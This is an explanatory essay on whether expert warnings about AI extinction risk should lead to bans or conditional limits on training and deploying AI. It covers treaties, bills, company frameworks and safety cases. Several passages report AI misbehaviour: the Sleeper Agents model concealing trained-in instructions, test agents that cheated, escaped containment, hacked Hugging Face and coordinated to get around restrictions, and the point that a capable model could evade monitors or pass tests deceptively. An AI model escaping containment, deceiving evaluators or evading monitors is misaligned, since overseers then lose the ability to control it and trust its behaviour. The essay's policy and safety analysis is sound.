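# Should Expert Agreement on AI Extinction Risk Lead to Limits on Which AI Systems Are Trained and Deployed?

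## How mitigating AI risk differs from limiting AI systems

Many leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Governments that believe them can let companies build advanced systems and try to make those systems less dangerous, or they can forbid some systems. Legislators have so far mostly taken the first approach. A number of scientists, campaigners and politicians now argue that the experts' agreement is itself a reason to forbid some systems.

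### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list biological attacks, wars and police-state repression among the dangers of advanced AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They judge that humanity could probably survive these dangers, and they are more worried about systems capable enough to disempower people permanently.

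Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The worry arises because an automated training process, rather than engineers writing code line by line, determines a model's behaviour. This process sets billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty how the resulting model will act in situations unlike its training. People also use "loss of control" more loosely. When Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to the US Senate about "loss-of-control incidents", they meant particular episodes with unreleased models rather than a permanent condition.

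Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the set keeps changing. Lawmakers who need a fixed definition often use a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, the threshold was more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

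Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, but definitions vary. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, also includes systems that only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that equalled people in many fields and surpassed them in none would meet the bill's definition but not the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

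Mitigation policies let developers build an AI system but reduce the harm it may do, through testing, safeguards, monitoring, security and incident response. Limits are policies that forbid training or deploying some class of systems, temporarily or permanently. Training is the computation that produces a model, and deployment is putting that model to use.

### From disclosure to prohibition

Disclosure is the mildest instrument, since a company can publish an alarming document and still release the model. The standard American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is carrying it out a year after its passage. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised its core duty as requiring large developers to publish a protocol that explains how they assess and reduce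 risk and how they secure their models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, transparency rules usually cover two documents, a safety framework for the whole company and a "model card" for a particular release.

Testing lets someone other than the developer examine the system. According to Roll Call, a news outlet covering Congress, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Even compulsory testing can leave the release decision to the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

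Required safeguards go further, because the government sets standards that developers must meet. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate that the most advanced systems pose "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They therefore asked for binding federal safety standards and compulsory independent audits, but not a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, also signed. This is consistent with its campaign, because the signatories described their demands as a minimum.

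Requiring approval before deployment makes release prohibited by default. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which no advanced model could be released without the government's consent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The idea had some industry support as early as 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

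Requiring approval before training moves the decision to a point when nobody can yet test the finished system. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer would need approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. That range is low by current standards. Its top is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

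A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying systems above some level. The best-known example is the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023. A prohibition is a legal ban with penalties. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what its sponsors call "the corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

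On this scale, a measure goes beyond mitigation once someone outside the company can refuse to let a system be trained or deployed. A compulsory test and a licence may involve the same experts running the same evaluations on the same model, but after a bad result the licensing body can refuse permission, whereas a test alone leaves the decision to the company.

Some proposals sit close to that line. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House "kill switch" bill described in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Under a power to block, a system is lawful until the government acts against it, so the regulator has to show danger,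 whereas a licence requirement makes the system unlawful until the developer shows it is safe and the government approves it. Both are conditional limits, meaning limits that depend on a stated danger sign or safety condition. Safeguards can also become limits. If a law required proof that a system could never escape human control, and no developer could supply that proof, the requirement would work as a ban.

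### Three public statements

The call for limits predates most of these bills. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the proposal would not stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market, and suggested computation as the measure of a system's power. It also conceded that the work would take longer than six months. More than 31,000 people signed the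 letter, but no pause followed.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran companies that the March letter had asked to stop. They could all sign because doing so did not commit them to any particular policy.

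The word "mitigating" had a looser meaning in the 2023 statement than in the definition above. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers cited international cooperation on nuclear war as the model for what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute backed the statement the same day and interpreted it broadly. Its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) recommended audits before large training runs, approval before deployment, as for new medicines, and a pause on systems well beyond the state of the art. Scher and colleagues later called a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" of the risk that AI takes over. We therefore cannot infer from a signature on the 2023 statement whether the signatory favours or opposes limits.

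The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, explicitly calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement's launch to 22 October 2025. It has more than 71,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but the launch announcement lists no head of a leading AI company among its notable signatories.

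The preambles show that what the experts agreed on shifted from a danger to a policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety wanted to make widely known how many experts take AI's most severe risks seriously. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute used almost the same wording for the number of experts "who oppose a rush to superintelligence".

The pause letter came first of the three texts, and the 2025 statement is stricter than it in one respect and looser in another, so the texts do not progress steadily from mild to strict. The 2025 prohibition has conditions for lifting it but no end date. However, it applies to a class of systems that did not yet exist, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next model larger than GPT-4. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed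 all three texts, as insisting that the 2025 proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions used here, the proposal is a conditional limit, and its strictness depends on how hard the conditions are to meet.

### From consensus to limits

People in this debate use "consensus" to mean either agreement that AI is dangerous or agreement that superintelligence is safe. They cite the first as a reason to impose a limit. Sanders relied on it in the spring of 2026, when he proposed to halt the construction of large AI data centres. The opening findings of his bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), quote the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The 2025 statement requires the second kind of agreement before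 a limit is lifted.

A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent adds to the agreement that AI is dangerous and, for the same reason, stands in the way of agreement that it is safe. If scientists split evenly, there is no consensus to justify either imposing a limit or lifting one, so the same state of opinion supports opposite policies depending on whether a limit already exists. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its 2023 FAQs that it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. The 2025 statement calls only for "broad" consensus, but does not specify how broad or who would judge.

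The argument that runs from the experts' agreement to limits has five steps:

1. Experts agree that the existential risk from advanced AI is serious.
2. Their agreement is good reason to believe that it is.
3. Mitigation would leave too much of the risk in place.
4. Limits would lower the risk further.
5. The reduction is worth what the limits cost.

Whether limits are worth having depends on how much they would reduce the risk as well as how large it is. Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe if governments rely on mitigation, *q* the probability if they impose limits, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the limits, with *L* and *C* in the same units. Limits are worth having if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Expert warnings are mainly evidence about *p*. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 6 percent, limits reduce the risk by four percentage points. But if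 limits only moved the work to a less careful country, so that *q* was also 10 percent, they would have no benefit to justify their cost, even if the experts were right about the danger.

Supporters of a prohibition accept all five steps. Scher and colleagues start from expert estimates of around 10 percent, argue that no regulator knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and conclude that only a halt would be enough. They acknowledge that the downsides include losing benefits from AI and giving up America's technological lead, and that the fourth step depends on other countries. They estimate that if America halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

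Those who would continue development under conditional limits agree about the danger but reject the third step for now. They think mitigation can hold the risk down until particular warning signs appear, and would impose limits then. Opponents of limits differ more over which step they reject. Some reject the second because they doubt that expert opinion about an unprecedented technology is strong evidence. Others accept the danger but reject the fourth or fifth step, because they think rivals would carry on or the lost benefits would be too large. Trump raised the objection about rivals in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

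A person can also move along the scale without changing his mind about the danger. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress must heed the experts' warnings, and he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising remedies. Less than three months later, he introduced the bill that would require a licence for every advanced model.

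## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Problem*, MIRI's main public statement of its case, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act soon and aggressively. Two other organisations campaign for a prohibition. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, briefs legislators, and the Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 statement. Sanders and Casar have taken up the cause in Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence on UK soil and to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government says a ban is not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70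 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a prohibition, whether or not MIRI's estimate is right, because the nuclear industry and others already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Their argument does assume that developers cannot make superintelligence safe the way engineers usually do, by letting a system fail and then fixing it.

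### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes this claim at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander. The engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to fix a battery problem accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The system for correcting errors was itself vulnerable to error, and an off switch for a superintelligence could be too.

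His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had tested the probe, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. NASA could build other probes afterwards, whereas nobody would be left to apply the lesson of a failure that killed everyone.

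Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. In a passage quoted in the replies to Yudkowsky's post, Christiano expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Yudkowsky replies that he never denied this. He argues that people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on the results for systems strong enough to do so. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending him ten dollars. So the two men mainly disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and analogies to a lost space probe or a small loan can't settle that.

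### Safeguards tested on weaker systems

MIRI has more specific reasons for expecting the lessons not to carry over. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods of making current models behave, trains a model to produce answers that human raters would score highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system proposes a plan too complex for them to follow, they can only score how good it looks, so the training rewards plans that look good whether or not they are.

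Testing has a related weakness, because a capable system could pass by behaving well until it had a real opportunity to seize power. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions and the model did not reveal them during evaluation. The result is evidence that tests can miss deception, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces it, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to hide its behaviour.

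Supporters of prohibition also quote the developers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", and ten months later it disbanded the team it had set up to find one. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems, since users can still get models to break their rules and models still lie to users despite their makers' best efforts. These failures show that today's training is imprecise, but MIRI relies mostly on theoretical argument for the further claim that the problem becomes unmanageable as systems grow more capable.

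### Why developers do not stop by themselves

Scher and colleagues describe company heads as stuck in a collective action problem, which could explain why they continue developing AI even if they believe the danger is real. Suppose a company thinks a superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and expects that if it holds back, a rival will build one six months later. If it stopped, it would lose the market and remove almost none of the risk. Its rivals can reason the same way, so they may all continue at a level of risk that none would accept if its decision alone determined whether superintelligence was built. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

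For the same reason, Miotti thinks a technical breakthrough would not be enough. If one company learned how to control a superintelligence, a less careful company could build one without using that method.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for ControlAI, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in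 its framework.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Supporters of a prohibition conclude that a developer should have to show that a superintelligence is safe before building it. Like a licence requirement, this moves the burden of proof from the government to the company. This matters most when nobody can show that the system is either dangerous or safe, because the company then has to stop. ControlAI thinks our situation is at least that bad, and states in *Superintelligent AI* that no method exists to contain or control such a system.

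This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a threat of serious and irreversible harm can justify preventive action before scientists are certain of the harm. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former UK defence secretary Des Browne draws a comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that today's AI scientists have no such calculation.

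In a written statement for the US Senate, Stuart Russell argued that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell has since called for developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold, noting that society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. He has suggested a limit of perhaps one in 100 million a year for extinction, according to an unofficial summary of a question-and-answer session on the website Stellar Moments. A 10 percent risk spread over a decade is about 1 percent a year, which is a million times that limit.

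Drug approval and aviation certification already require makers to show that their products are safe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call such systems approval regulation, in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and decides on a licence partly or wholly by their results. A drug company that cannot show its product to be safe and effective may not sell it, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. Prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe would be similar in that respect, and both industries have kept operating under the requirement.

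The comparison is weaker on evidence. Drug regulators can count how many patients in a trial fell ill, and aviation regulators have test flights, component records and past accidents. Counting failures works when people can survive them and there are many trials. If *n* independent trials pass without a failure, a regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so it would take about three million clean trials to support a limit of one in a million. There have been no trials of superintelligence, and the first failure could cause human extinction.

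Nuclear power is a closer match. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown without millions of years of operating data because they know the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts and understand the physics well. AI developers have no comparable account of how the parts of a model produce its behaviour.

Carpenter and Ezell identify further problems, including the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about which harms to look for. Drug law is also more permissive at the start, since a company can usually make a new compound in its laboratory without approval and needs permission only to give it to people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a project of the Future of Life Institute, applies the drug comparison only to chatbots, which would be tested before release. It would require review before development for highly autonomous systems that are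 not obviously controllable, and it would prohibit superintelligence.

### Why the limits would cover training

If the law restricted only release, a company could still train a superintelligence and keep it in-house. Supporters of a prohibition think that stepping in only at release would be too late, partly because a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. AI systems being tested looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the information they needed. Sanders's office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a breach in which more than 1,000 of its agents had found their way online and coordinated to get around its restrictions.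 These systems were far from superintelligent, so the episode is not direct evidence of an extinction risk, but it does show that a model can escape containment before it is released.

A company could also use an unreleased system for AI research. Scher and colleagues worry that such a system would find more efficient training methods, allowing developers to reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips and undermining limits on hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called in September 2026 for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he also asked for licences at two stages, before development and before release.

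Theft is another reason, since someone who copied a trained model's weights could use the model without repeating the training or obeying a ban on deployment. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that once a model exists that is dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive measures.

Scher and colleagues would set the limit on training conservatively because, they argue, the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. If it had one, the arguments above might still allow training up to that point. A conservative limit also stops the training of many systems that would have been harmless.

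### Permanent and liftable bans

Most of the prohibition's advocates want a ban that can end. The prohibition in the 2025 statement is conditional, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory, titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. MIRI wants no superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can build it without destroying themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would prevent its creation "under present conditions". Scher and colleagues suggest that ending the ban might require an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to build it. They expect this could take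 decades, and MIRI thinks it could take several generations of researchers.

Sanders wants a permanent ban, but his reasons better support one that can be lifted once certain conditions are met. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". A ban based on that description would not cover a system that people could control. His office's summary of the bill, however, covers any system that surpasses human intelligence, whether or not anyone can control it. Yet his main argument is that companies are losing control of their technology, which supports a ban only for as long as it remains true. A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but developers would have to persuade it to pass a new law, whereas under a conditional ban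 they could try to meet requirements set in advance.

Some people support a ban for reasons that no safety research could address. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", as quoted by Hardin. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, thinks superintelligence is by definition a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never agree that it is safe, and the ban he endorsed would be permanent in practice. Miotti names no condition for lifting the prohibition he proposes, though he bases his case on there being "no technical solution in sight".

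### Whether precaution also counts against a ban

One objection is that delay is dangerous too. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Deaths from diseases that AI would have cured would also be irreversible. A precautionary rule against every action that might cause irreversible harm would therefore also prohibit the ban itself.

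Supporters of a liftable ban can reply that if a government wrongly bans superintelligence, a later one can lift the ban and most of the benefits will still arrive, though late, whereas nobody can correct the mistake if a company wrongly builds it. This seems right to the extent that losing everyone is worse than even a very large number of deaths. But the reply works only if the ban can end, because a permanent ban would make the loss of the benefits permanent too. The irreversibility argument therefore favors a ban with conditions for lifting it.

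Supporters also say the ban would leave most useful AI alone. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to build controllable tools for health, energy and education. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow existing models to remain in use, along with new specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The treaty would still prohibit much more than superintelligence, including training runs smaller than those behind models already in use in 2025.

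A government that monitors chips and researchers to enforce a prohibition could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the alternative is worse. They estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that did obey its makers, one to ten people might control it.

### Whether anyone could meet the requirement

The other common objection is that requiring proof of safety amounts to a permanent ban. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the federal reviews of new models, arguing that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". If regulators have no standard for today's models, they are unlikely to have one for superintelligence.

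MIRI's researchers do not ask for mathematical proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers its title question "No", because a proof about how an AI would behave could rest on mistaken assumptions about the real world. Russell's thresholds also allow some risk. They require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. According to Stellar Moments, when companies say they do not know how to meet any numerical limit on risk, he answers that nobody would accept this excuse from the nuclear industry.

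That answers the complaint that the requirement is unfair, but it leaves open whether anyone could meet it. MIRI's own argument makes the requirement harder to meet. Scher and colleagues would accept a long record of success in alignment research as part of the case for lifting the halt. But during the halt, researchers could build that record only on systems weaker than superintelligence, and MIRI holds that results from weaker systems do not carry over. It also writes that a theory connecting weaker systems to superintelligence could be tested only once, on an actual superintelligence.

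The remaining option is an argument from theory strong enough to act on without a test. Browne's example shows that this is possible, since the scientists of 1945 used calculations to rule out igniting the atmosphere. They had well-established physics and needed to show only that one reaction was very unlikely. The Mars Observer's engineers also had good physics, but they needed every part of a new machine to work. In a talk titled *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell calls for AI systems that are safe by construction, so that confidence in them would come from their design rather than from testing. If researchers never find such a design, a ban that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be safe will be permanent. Yudkowsky would accept that outcome. He writes that an aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that made people immortal would refuse, because science has no good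 enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He says a sensible engineer would refuse to build a superintelligence today for the same reason.

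## The case for continued development with limits triggered by evidence

Many people who build frontier AI accept that nobody can yet show a superintelligence would be safe, but they would continue development, strengthening safeguards as systems become more capable and halting only if stated danger signs appear. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the general method, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists a commitment to halt development among the features that early company policies shared.

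### How a trigger works

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

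OpenAI tests for these capabilities with automated evaluations, then with slower work such as having experts try to elicit them. An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It has committed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

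In August 2026 OpenAI applied these rules to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitors. Much of the training and testing that did not yet meet the new standard stayed paused. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call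 for a slowdown in new developments*, reported in mid-September that OpenAI had also delayed Astra's launch to strengthen its safeguards. The company has since released the model.

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have crossed the threshold, which is the cautious way to apply one. But the thresholds are written descriptions rather than test scores, so someone has to judge whether a set of results fits them, and the framework leaves that judgment to the company.

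### Safety cases

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. It can do this with a safety case, the structured argument that Russell's thresholds would require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe while the company monitors its use may be unsafe if anyone can download it freely.

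Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at hacking. The developer might claim that the training run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and support this with two narrower claims. The first is that the model cannot reach the internet from its training environment, and simulated attacks on the environment could provide evidence for this. The second is that monitors would catch the model in time if it did reach the internet, and drills with planted misbehaviour could provide evidence for that. A reviewer can then challenge each claim and its evidence separately.

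The reviewer must also check whether the safeguards would fail together. If containment fails in 1 run out of 100 and the monitors miss 1 escape out of 100, an undetected escape happens in 1 run out of 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because a model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to evade the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors miss every escape, and the risk of an undetected escape is 1 in 100 runs.

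*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, OpenAI wants this documentation to be a full safety case, but for now it treats that as "an aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

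How strict the policy is depends on how rigorous the required safety cases must be. Companies can write structured documentation now and keep training, but a legal demand for safety cases as rigorous as those for a nuclear plant might amount to a ban.

### The 2024 proposal and what governments have adopted

The best-known early statement of this position is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao and 22 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked companies to make "if-then" commitments that specify the safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. They asked governments for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development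 and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, until adequate protections existed.

An automatic trigger is attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can agree on it in advance. Someone who expects slow progress should expect the strict rules to apply rarely. Researchers who had jointly proposed such triggers later supported different policies. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, while Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who now hold senior posts at Meta and Google, signed a milder employee statement in 2026.

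Companies have adopted much of what the paper proposed. According to Anthropic, more than 16 had committed to follow safety and security plans by early 2025. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a plan and follow it, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models under both laws. It applies to released models and to some internal ones where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

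Governments have adopted much less of their part of this approach. Congress has not passed a law that sets automatic triggers or requires licenses, although Hashim and colleagues think the Trump administration already controls releases in a way that resembles licensing. Several pending bills would require government approval.

### From triggers to a slower pace

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the danger arrives. Suppose a company needs three months to get from a worrying test result to working safeguards. If capability grows by one unit a month, the company has to set its trigger at least three units below the dangerous level. If growth speeds up to three units a month, that trigger leaves only one month. The company must move the trigger to nine units below the dangerous level, prepare safeguards faster, or slow development.

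In 2026 many people in the industry came to think that growth was speeding up because AI was doing more of the research. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and it asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

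The employees were therefore asking for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. They didn't say which danger signs would trigger one or commit their employers to anything. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

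Amodei's position changed over a longer period. In early 2025 Anthropic was asking governments mainly to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure risks. By June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thought transparency was no longer enough. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

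His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
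3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing means companies would take the time needed to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He wrote that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

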